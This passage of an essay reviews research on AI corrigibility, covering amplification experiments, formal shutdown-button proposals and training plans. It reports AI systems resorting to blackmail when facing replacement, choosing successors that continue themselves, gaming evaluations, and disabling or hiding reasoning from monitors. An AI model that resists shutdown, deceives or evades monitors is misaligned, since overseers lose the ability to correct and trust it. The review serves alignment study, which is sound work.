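A few newer experiments bear on the inductive step. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a trait, such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on text written by the previous one. When every generation started from the same original model, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew markedly in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

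A small fault does not usually grow, which is reassuring, but corrigibility may fade just as easily because the process does not favour good traits over bad ones. Traits grew reliably when the experimenters kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. A company that continually updates one deployed model is doing something similar, so developers who want a stable invariant have a reason to restart from an earlier model in each round. Christiano's step is difficult because each generation must be more capable than the last, and the experiments did not require this.

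Distillation can also transmit traits that the overseer doesn't see. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even after experimenters have filtered out every visible trace of it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and treats it as a general vulnerability. If it occurred in iterated amplification, H could read every answer from a team, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a fault. However, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the effect occurs mainly when the two models start from the same weights, and only under low-rank training, a low-compute method that restricts how much of the network can change. A developer could avoid both conditions, though agents in a series would often share their starting weights.

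The least encouraging results concern overseers facing a stronger system they don't trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies a chain in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step. It measures skill in Elo points, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 percent in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia and about 10 percent in two others, one of which involved hidden backdoors in code. The chance fell further for stronger systems. At these rates, a plan that needs every round to succeed would probably fail. Christiano hopes the next system won't be an opponent, but if it is, these results suggest that the overseer would offer little protection.

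### Is an AI trainer neutral?

Frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes, so Yudkowsky's distinction between gradient descent and an AI trainer now matters in practice. The best evidence against his view is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), which started with a model that was plainly not aligned, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, and gave it a document describing how it should behave. The model wrote more than 14,000 practice dilemmas, checked them, answered each one 16 times with the document in view, and graded its own answers. It then learned to give the best answers without the document. This is close to a round of amplification and distillation, with the document in place of H.

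In a test where an email agent learns that it is about to be replaced, the model resorted to blackmail, leaked secrets or let someone die in 79.1 percent of runs before training and 3.8 percent afterwards. On a separate test of tendencies such as evading shutdown and deceiving people, its rate of bad responses fell from 56.6 to 19.7 percent. So an AI with serious faults could still train those faults down, which should have been impossible if a trainer must already be aligned. Perhaps the model was not trying to protect its faults. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, and they warn that the model may have recognised some of the tests as tests.

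Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that this neutrality can be fragile. They asked five open models to configure a more capable successor. In 96 percent of answers, the models chose a successor that would follow the operator. Hao and Ho then trained copies of the models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, with no mention of preferences or intentions. Copies that learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose a successor that would follow the operator in only 41 to 46 percent of answers. In most of their other answers, they chose a successor that would be a continuation of themselves. Copies that learned to identify with their exact weights, which a successor can't share, still chose one that would follow the operator in 85 percent of answers.

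These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so they may not predict what a model would do with real control over training. Still, they are the kind of result one would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right, since nobody had trained the models to favour themselves.

Models that do real alignment research are also not quite neutral. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude outperformed human researchers within five days but repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. When Anthropic applied their winning method to a production model, it brought no significant improvement. In a later and larger study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. The monitor caught them largely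 because the AI researchers still tended to mention the cheating in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

Anthropic chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, partly because an automated researcher is more dangerous where flawed human judgment would miss its errors. Christiano, however, designed iterated amplification for work that no benchmark covers.

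## Can corrigibility be designed before a capable AI exists?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over whether corrigibility survives each round of training, but they didn't agree on an exact definition of it. Other researchers have tried to define it by describing an agent mathematically, giving it a goal, and working out what it would do about its off-switch. This work doesn't require a capable AI, so it can start at any time.

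### The conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a first attempt at the goal they want, U_N, which may contain mistakes. They also have a goal, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single goal that meets five conditions:

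1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The third condition is there because an agent that wanted to be shut down but couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

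Some obvious ideas fail. Programmers could penalise the agent for deceiving them or blocking the shutdown button, but it would still gain by misleading them and would look for methods that the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose its goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would investigate, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

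### Compensating an agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to destroy an AI with a detonator at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator is used, and Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea.

Suppose an agent values running at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a one-in-two chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent can disable the button or press it itself, and either action subtracts 1 from its payoff. If it leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, its payoff is 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

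Now the programmers add compensation, which the agent receives whenever it shuts down after a press:

| The agent's choice | No compensation | Compensation of 10 | Compensation of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button itself | −1 | 9 | 13 |

The agent does best by leaving the button alone when the compensation is 10. It disables the button if the compensation is too low and presses it if the compensation is too high.

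The right amount also changes over time. If the agent has a stroke of luck and running becomes worth 50, compensation of 10 is no longer enough. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate it for every action a that the agent might take:

compensation(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E is the expected value. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if nobody will.

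This last property gives the agent no reason to keep its own button working. Suppose the button's wire breaks and the agent loses 0.1 by repairing it. If it makes the repair, it gets 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button, but if it leaves the wire broken, it gets 10.

The fourth condition fails in the same way. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones. Its programmers want the drones to land safely if the AI shuts down, so they give a crash a very low rating. But the compensation cancels that rating, so the AI won't give up even a little to prepare for a safe landing. Likewise, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would leave out the stop function if including it took any effort.

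The agent can also exploit the compensation. In an example from Soares and colleagues, U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so an agent that just watches expects 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation after tails. The arm raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10 without changing the coin. A more powerful agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

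Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with successors, because the method depends on cancelling the loss from a bad shutdown. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define. For example, an AI halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every crane at once.

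Armstrong and Laurent Orseau later worked on the learning rule instead of the goal. They showed that, with some learning algorithms, repeated interruptions don't distort what the agent eventually learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training. The paper still describes designing an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

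### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. In his main example, an agent's goal is to reach a target tile on a grid. It has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct path disables these requests. If developers don't intervene, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If they forbid refusals, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it keeps crossing the request tile until it receives a request.

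The earlier numbers fit this example too. Say that the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and the chance of a request is one half. Under the original goal, going straight and refusing is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and going straight and accepting is worth 5. The transformation has four steps:

1. Developers let the agent refuse requests for free. The detour now has no advantage, because the agent can get the same protection without it.
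2. They make the agent short-sighted. It receives its whole reward for an action as soon as it chooses the action, and that reward equals the action's predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent no longer has to keep running to collect later rewards.
3. They calculate this value as if the agent were going to refuse all requests, even if it accepts them. Going straight now scores 10 and the detour scores 9, whether or not the agent accepts.
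4. They add a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.5, going straight and accepting scores 10.5, which is the best available.

The new reward for an action a in situation s is Q(s, a, refuse), plus the bonus δ if the agent accepts requests. Q is the long-run value under the original goal.

This also removes the incentive to build the arm in the coin example. Hudson's calculation assumes that the agent would refuse the arm's shutdown request and carry on, so a coin that landed tails would still be worth nothing.

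Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until the first request arrives. The original goal must not include keeping the agent's goals the same. The proof about performance also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Hudson adds that blocking requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason not to block them.

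The basic version doesn't cover successors. An extension penalises any action that creates an incorrigible agent, but developers must already know which actions those are. Hudson suggests starting by penalising actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That might work for a while, but a capable agent could find other ways to build or recruit helpers.

He tested the idea by training small neural networks in a version of the grid. The designated shutdown tile sent a request 90 percent of the time. Networks trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs in the two settings where this tile was active, so they accepted almost every request. Networks trained with four other methods accepted shutdown in fewer than 10 percent of runs. One of these methods made refusal impossible, and in 63 to 80 percent of runs those networks learned to disable the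 designated channel instead. This is good evidence that making refusal impossible can backfire even in a very simple world.

In a second grid, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update to their goal. Overall, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation. But agents trained with that reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and went looking for one that would trigger an update.

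Hudson's test on language models is much weaker evidence. He gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would block their code if it detected cheating in their reasoning. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 percent of the time. With a prompt based on the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to almost zero. But the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that they followed this instruction. They cheated as often as before, as they should have, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

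### Nayebi's ranked values

Hudson starts with whatever goal the developers have. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) specifies a small set of safety values and ranks the agent's task below all of them.

He begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward over time. No single reward function meets all five of the 2015 conditions across every environment where such an agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause a catastrophe that its reward wrongly counts as good. This doesn't contradict Hudson's proof, because its transformed agent ignores future rewards.

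Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores and adds them with very unequal weights. In each round of his model, the agent can bypass the off-switch and act, propose an action and wait for a human's approval, or turn itself off. The weights below are one set that satisfies his inequalities if the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and any irreversible step receives the full penalty.

| Value | How the agent scores | Example weight |
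|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or turning itself off | 43 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch stays as usable as before, down to −1 if not | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Caution | 0 if its options stay open, down to −1 if not | 21 |
| The task | The ordinary task score | 1 |

If the agent acts alone instead of waiting for approval, it loses 2 × 43 = 86 points on deference. The most it could gain is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 20 on the task, for a total of 85. It can't gain on access to the switch, because acting alone means bypassing the switch. The agent therefore scores higher by waiting, whatever the task.

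For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the off switch usable, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. Such an agent asks permission for everything, which Hubinger would count as a failure of performance competitiveness.

Real agents would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error), where C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights in the table, C is about 2.3, so if the combined error in parentheses were 0.1 points, the chance of failure would be at most 23 percent. The scoring error here is the largest error in any possible situation. Developers can measure the average error on a test set, but a model with a low average error could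 still be badly wrong in a rare case that matters.

Another theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. It assumes that these new agents inherit all five values, so it doesn't give the original agent a reason to pass them on. The theorem also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. With a discount factor γ, a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. Each safety margin has to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score the weights allow. But the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the inequality can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

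Such an agent would weight the next step less than a ninth as heavily as the current one. Hudson's original grid agents had a γ of 0.95, and an agent that has to plan a long project would need a similar value. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the agents that people worry about most.

Nayebi also distinguishes corrigible agents from beneficial ones. A corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves bad actions, so his proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant overseer who rejects an action whenever shutting the agent down looks better. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no program can determine in every case whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will stop. But checking the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

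In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for an agent that changes its own values or gets a human to change them. This protects the safety values from tampering, but it is hard to reconcile with the broader idea of corrigibility, in which overseers may need to correct safety values they got wrong.

### What a proof can settle in advance

Theoretical work can show that a corrigible goal is at least coherent. Under Hudson's assumptions, his construction shows that, for a large class of goals, an agent can work hard at a task and also let people interrupt it, which one might reasonably have thought impossible.

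Early design work can also expose mistakes with little effort, as when Soares and colleagues found the coin problem with a few lines of algebra. Developers might not find it by testing an ordinary model, because a weak agent wouldn't think of building the arm, and a strong one might first try it when a lot was at stake.

Pessimistic proofs also depend on their assumptions, though. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it has a preference about whether the button is pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about interference for its own sake. Thorstad objects that being asked to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the street, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could behave similarly, and then the theorem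 wouldn't apply to it.

The largest gap is between specifying a goal and instilling it. These proofs assume that an agent maximises a given function, or comes close. Developers of language models can't write such a function into a network. They reward behaviour, and the network may learn something else that earned the same rewards. Hudson thinks that training on his transformed reward would probably produce corrigible behaviour even in a network that doesn't really maximise anything, because accepting updates always earns more reward than refusing them. Nayebi writes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of learning the five scores accurately. Yudkowsky sees that problem as most of the difficulty, because he doubts that training reliably produces the aims its designers intended.

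One proposal began as a theorem and has since been applied to trained language models. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning $10 in an hour to earning $5 in an hour, but it would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Thornley proves that these preferences, together with other conditions, make the agent neutral about when it shuts down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains that a neutral agent never gives anything up to make one running time more likely than another.

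In that paper, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a reward based on this idea, then tested them in a new setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1 percent or fewer afterwards. These results are encouraging because the models had not trained in that setting, but the theorem describes an agent that never pays, and these models still paid about a quarter of the time.

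The specification may also sacrifice too much usefulness. Thorstad describes an agent that collects coins and has two moves left, but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues report that their trained agents were more useful than ordinary ones, but they measured each agent only against the best it could have done in the time it had, which leaves out the coins lost by stopping early.

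Defenders of the formal work can reply that developers need to understand a target before they can train a model towards it. Soares and colleagues used their shutdown button to learn what corrigible reasoning requires, and never expected to install it in a real agent. Hudson's grid experiments support this reply, because a plausible-sounding reward for accepting updates taught some agents to seek updates out. The reply matters even more to researchers who want corrigibility to be a model's only training goal, since the model would have no other values to limit the damage from a bad definition.

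But the reply is too strong as a general rule. Developers have trained models to be helpful and polite without formally defining either, by giving examples and correcting failures as they appeared. That can work for corrigibility too, as long as the failures show up while people can still correct them. The case for understanding corrigibility first is strongest for failures like the coin trick, which a model may not show until it is capable enough to benefit from them.

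## How capable must a model be before it can learn corrigibility?

Almost any system can learn by example to be corrigible in the narrow sense of accepting shutdown. The small networks in Hudson's grid world had no language and no notion of an overseer, yet they learned to accept nearly every shutdown request. Corrigibility in the broad sense is harder to learn, because an agent that warns its owner about a mistake she hasn't noticed, or leaves her a way to undo its work, has to predict what she would want to know and what she would object to.

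### Predicting an objection

In 2017, Christiano considered an agent that chooses between actions by predicting how happy its overseer would say she was with each one. He argued that even without an accurate model of her preferences, the agent could fairly easily predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button and that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

Suppose a scheduling assistant could get better ratings by hiding cancelled meetings from its user. Devising this plan requires working out what she will conclude from her calendar, what she would do if she knew the truth, and how to keep it from her. Predicting that she would object is easier, because the assistant only has to recognise from a description of the plan that it misleads her. A system capable of devising the plan should therefore be able to predict her objection.

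Yudkowsky thought Christiano was calling the prediction easy because it is easy for humans. Christiano replied that for any kind of mind, judging whether a given plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a plan that does. If he is right, a model needs only enough ability to recognise the deceptions it could invent, so there is no fixed level it must reach before it can learn corrigibility. Its predictions should also improve as it gets smarter, and researchers would see long in advance whether models predict well enough.

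The argument covers only situations like those in training. Christiano set aside the risk that the predictions would fail in other situations. He thought the best remedy for that risk was adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it could think through the principle of corrigibility more deeply. Christiano expected the AI to learn corrigible habits of reasoning from people who supervised its reasoning step by step, rather than treat corrigibility as a principle to think through.

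The argument doesn't cover harm that nobody planned. If the scheduling assistant learns that cheerful summaries lead to fewer questions, it may write more of them until its user no longer knows what is going on. It can do this without devising a deception, so we can't infer that it can recognise one.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In 2018 the researcher Wei Dai asked whether iterated amplification could pass on what people know about being corrigible. The method breaks work into small pieces, partly because some inputs might manipulate or confuse whoever reads them. Small pieces are safer, but Dai thought that dividing the work this way would also lose something important.

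He compared the problem to translation. A good translator knows much about a language that she can't state as rules, and she can use this knowledge only by reading whole sentences in context. "They let him go", for example, can mean that they released him or fired him. A helper who sees one or two words at a time may choose the wrong meaning without realising there was another.

Dai thought corrigibility depends on similar knowledge. When he tries to be corrigible himself, he forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about her and people in general. He uses it to work out what her request means, then looks for an action that balances the request, her values and, most importantly, her control of the situation. He can't explain how he does most of this. Helpers who saw only small pieces would take requests too literally and have little judgment about what the user needs.

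The amplified system could instead learn about people from books and videos, and by asking them questions. But Dai couldn't see what amplification would then add to ordinary machine learning. Asking people questions would also bring back the original problem, since a large question might corrupt the person answering it and a small one would miss much of what she knows.

Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but he called the objection reasonable, not decisive. He hoped to find a core that would become better at understanding users as it was amplified, without ever starting to work against them.

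Christiano also thought much of the objection was about competence, not corrigibility. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make money and finding that it had secretly hacked into his bank without knowing he would consider this wrong. Christiano considered that AI incompetent. It would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew Dai would correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways Dai heard about problems. An AI has to do something extra to be incorrigible in this way, so Christiano thought developers had a better chance of preventing it.

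Dai and Christiano had been using the word "corrigibility" differently. Dai thought it required an ability to understand the user close to a human's. Christiano meant that the AI does its best to help the user stay in control, with no minimum level of skill. Dai added a note to his essay pointing out the difference.

Christiano's definition makes corrigibility easier to achieve but doesn't make the system more useful. Dai pointed out that an AI much worse than a typical person at understanding people would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. He thought that even a human-level AI built this way would be either dangerous or not generally useful. Christiano accepted that such an AI would make mistakes, some possibly serious, but he did not accept that it would be unacceptably dangerous.

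Their discussion also turned up an error that is easy to miss. Suppose H asks one helper "What does the user want?" and another "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the second helper takes its question literally, it will treat the first helper's answer as settled and any later correction from the user as an obstacle. Christiano preferred to ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves the helper a reason to check with her. Dai and another reader both misunderstood this example at first, although they knew the plan well.

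Modern language models avoid much of Dai's original difficulty. They learn from whole documents, so they pick up a lot of unstated knowledge about language and people before anyone splits a task into parts. But learning from documents in this way is the ordinary machine learning Dai had in mind when he asked what amplification would add.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Christiano hoped that agents would pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks developers have to train for it directly and should make it the agent's only goal. He expects any other goal, even curing cancer, to give an agent reasons to resist correction.

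In one of Harms's examples, an agent is buying groceries for its overseer, Alice, and has some money left over. It knows that Alice is sad and that ice cream usually cheers her up. An agent trained to serve her values would probably buy some, but Harms's corrigible agent would not, because she didn't ask for any. This also means that a purely corrigible agent would help an overseer build a weapon, after checking several times that she understood the consequences. Harms thinks misuse is probably the approach's greatest flaw.

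He set out a training plan in 2024:

1. Developers pretrain a model on a rich collection of text or video until it has a picture of the world and can write text that resembles a person's.
2. They continue this training and also start rewarding the model for matching examples of corrigible behaviour. In one example, the overseer asks the agent to collect an apple in the game Minecraft, and it does.
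3. They limit the model's speed and computing power so that researchers can still out-think it, then gradually give it tasks unlike those in training. They look for the smallest signs of incorrigible behaviour, correct them with new examples, and use tools that examine the model's internal workings.
4. Once everyone is very confident that the model is corrigible, they slowly make it more intelligent. If anything unexpected appears, they halt or partly reverse the increase until they have fixed it.

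Capability comes before corrigibility only in the first step, because a model needs some representation of the world to interpret the examples. From the second step onwards, capability and corrigibility increase together, and in the fourth step the developers allow more capability only while the model remains corrigible.

The plan therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on capability. The model must understand enough to learn from the examples, but researchers must be able to out-think it during the third step. Models passed the lower limit years ago. The strongest ones may already be close to the upper limit, since copies of Claude have outperformed human researchers on one alignment task. A developer following the plan today might have to start with a weaker model.

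### Who can label the examples?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that nobody understands corrigibility well enough to write the examples, so some labels will be wrong. A capable model will then learn to predict the labellers' mistakes instead of what they intended. Reviewers can catch careless mistakes, but not mistakes that come from a misunderstanding they share. Wentworth thinks this problem hardly arises for mathematical proofs, because people can check them almost without error.

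His objection to Christiano's argument is that a smarter model is better at predicting not only what its overseer will object to, but also which faults she will miss. If training rewards her approval, the model can learn to produce behaviour with those faults.

The examples in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) show how hard the labelling can be. In one, the overseer tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. The label is "false", because the agent is pursuing something other than her control. In another, the agent finds the refrigerator open, closes it without asking and then tells her. The label is "true", because she can warm the food later if she wanted it warm, but she can't reverse spoilage. A careful labeller could disagree with the second label and say the agent should have asked first.

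Wentworth's objection builds on his earlier essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for AI alignment, so researchers should focus on cases where it doesn't, such as problems that nobody can recognise.

Harms replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He agrees that his plan would probably fail, but not that anyone can know this in advance. He imagines a human-level AI whose training examples still contain errors after several people have checked each one. Its developers control how many copies run and how fast, read its reasoning and set traps for it. He then gives rough estimates of how likely each kind of problem is to end in disaster:

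| Problem | Chance of disaster | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump in ability | 25% | 75% |
| Deception or hidden faults | 50% | 50% |
| Confusion about what corrigibility is | 70% | 30% |

If the problems are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms considers the confusion that Wentworth emphasises the most likely of the three, but thinks corrigibility is much less complex than human values and that people can make progress on understanding it without trusting the AI. For example, they could run the AI's arguments through a series of paraphrasers and then have sceptical philosophers and researchers examine the result.

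Harms also expects a nearly corrigible AI to search its own mind for harmful plans. Wentworth answers that training selects only for what a model produces, not how it thinks. Developers could reward a model for reporting such a search, but it might learn to write the report without searching. Today's models already make up explanations of how they reached their answers.

Harms responds by comparing the AI to a student learning algebra. A few correct answers don't prove that the student understands it, because she might be cheating or relying on simple tricks. But if she also solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room and can explain the principles in an essay, each success is further evidence that she understands.

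Wentworth thinks this way of gathering evidence rarely works. In his view, people who test an easier stand-in for something they can't observe directly usually aren't measuring what they think they are. The results are then as likely to mislead as to inform, and he thinks people would do better to ignore them.

I think Harms's comparison also leaves out an important difference. An algebra teacher knows algebra, but the teachers in Wentworth's scenario share the student's misunderstanding, so harder tests may not reveal it. But some labelling errors matter much less than others. If the agent is wrong to close the refrigerator, its overseer finds out and can tell it to ask next time. The dangerous errors are those that make later correction harder, and people can label at least the obvious cases, such as lying to the overseer or disabling an off-switch.

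By November 2025, Harms had moved closer to Wentworth's position. He now expects tests to stop exposing faults well before an agent is dependably corrigible, unless researchers develop a much better theory of how minds work.

### Has anyone tried the plan?

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, the plan had led to essentially no experiments. No benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested it.

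That June, Potham and Harms had proposed training models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to check whether corrigibility holds up as models get larger. This would be a fairly direct way to find out how capable a model must be to learn corrigibility. In another proposed experiment, the overseer would tell a purely corrigible model to be helpful, harmless and honest with other users, then give it a conflicting instruction. The model should follow the new instruction.

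Potham and Harms had noticed that models learn unhelpful associations with the word "corrigibility" during pretraining, such as weighing the interests of many different people. They therefore invented a substitute, "anapartistic", and explained it through examples. A model may thus be capable enough to understand corrigibility and still misunderstand a request to be corrigible.

Harms now manages a fund for this research. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for the year. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, the first eight grants totaled $132,000, and more than 100 applicants had requested about $2.5 million. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), Harms still calls the field "very nascent". Many applicants wanted to show that current models sometimes behave incorrigibly, which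 he considers easy and not very interesting. He wants to know what an agent is trying to do and whether it points out its own flaws, not just whether it shuts down when asked.

The closest experiments tested only parts of the plan. Hudson's corrigible prompt almost entirely stopped language models from disabling their monitor, but he didn't train them on it. Zhang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to follow a written description of good behaviour, so models of that size can evidently understand such a description well enough to use it in training. But neither experiment made corrigibility the model's only goal or tested whether it lasted as the model became more capable.

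### Understanding without motivation

A model can correctly identify what its overseer wants and still not act on it. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that ignored stop requests had often first confirmed that the requests were genuine. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because these models already had the information they needed.

Byrnes explains the difference using human motivation. A person in debt can imagine being free of it, finds the thought appealing, and plans for it. She needs the concept of debt before she can want to escape it, but the concept alone doesn't make her want anything.

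Byrnes has suggested a rough way to give an AI a motivation of this kind. The AI watches many videos while people label the moments that show a chosen idea (his example is human flourishing). The labels train a component to respond when the AI's own thoughts involve that idea, and the AI then receives a reward whenever the component responds. Byrnes calls this a "lousy way" to do it, but thinks that with much more work it has some chance of succeeding.

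The method requires the AI to have the concept first, because no simple detector can recognise human flourishing, or an overseer who is in control, in the way that one could reward an agent for eating sugar from the start. The labels may also attach the reward to the wrong concept. Byrnes expects the component to respond partly to related concepts such as happiness and wisdom. With corrigibility, it might respond to looking obedient or pleasing the overseer, which would be Wentworth's problem again.

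The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful because language models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean early in pretraining, before developers try to shape their motives. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't give them the goal of spreading their genes. Carlsmith accepts that a model could understand helpfulness and honesty without caring about them, but he thinks learning these concepts so early makes them more likely to become part of its motives. As evidence, he notes that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that often carries over to new situations.

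He also thinks a model can follow instructions safely even if its motives are somewhat strange, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use despite making mistakes that no human would make. Still, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems whose motives we don't understand.

Human concepts may help models learn corrigibility less than they help them learn honesty. Models can read about many people who value honesty for its own sake, but Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or having their values changed by others. A model that acquired human-like motives might acquire that resistance too. Anthropic has tried to connect understanding with motivation by training a model first on documents that explain its rules and the reasons for them, and then on examples of following those rules.

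## Does it matter at what stage of training corrigibility is added?

Harms would pretrain a model first and then start rewarding it for corrigible behaviour. In 2026, developers usually train a large model in four stages, an order that the research group Geodesic describes in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*:

1. Pretraining on a very large amount of text.
2. Midtraining, which continues in the same way on a smaller and better collection of text.
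3. Behaviour training, in which the model learns from example conversations how an assistant should act, including when to refuse.
4. Reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model attempts huge numbers of programming problems and similar work, and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that succeed.

The last two stages make up post-training. Developers could teach corrigibility in any of the four stages. If they teach it late, it may change the model's existing habits only superficially. If they teach it early, later training may weaken or remove it. Researchers have tested both risks, though mostly with other kinds of good behaviour.

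### How easily later training undoes safety training

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that safety training added after pretraining often affects only the first few words of a response. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions about poison with "I can't help with that". If someone gets it to begin with "Sure, you will need", it may go on to give the recipe.

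Further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and training on bad examples of a single task can cause harmful behavior beyond that task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how, in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines.

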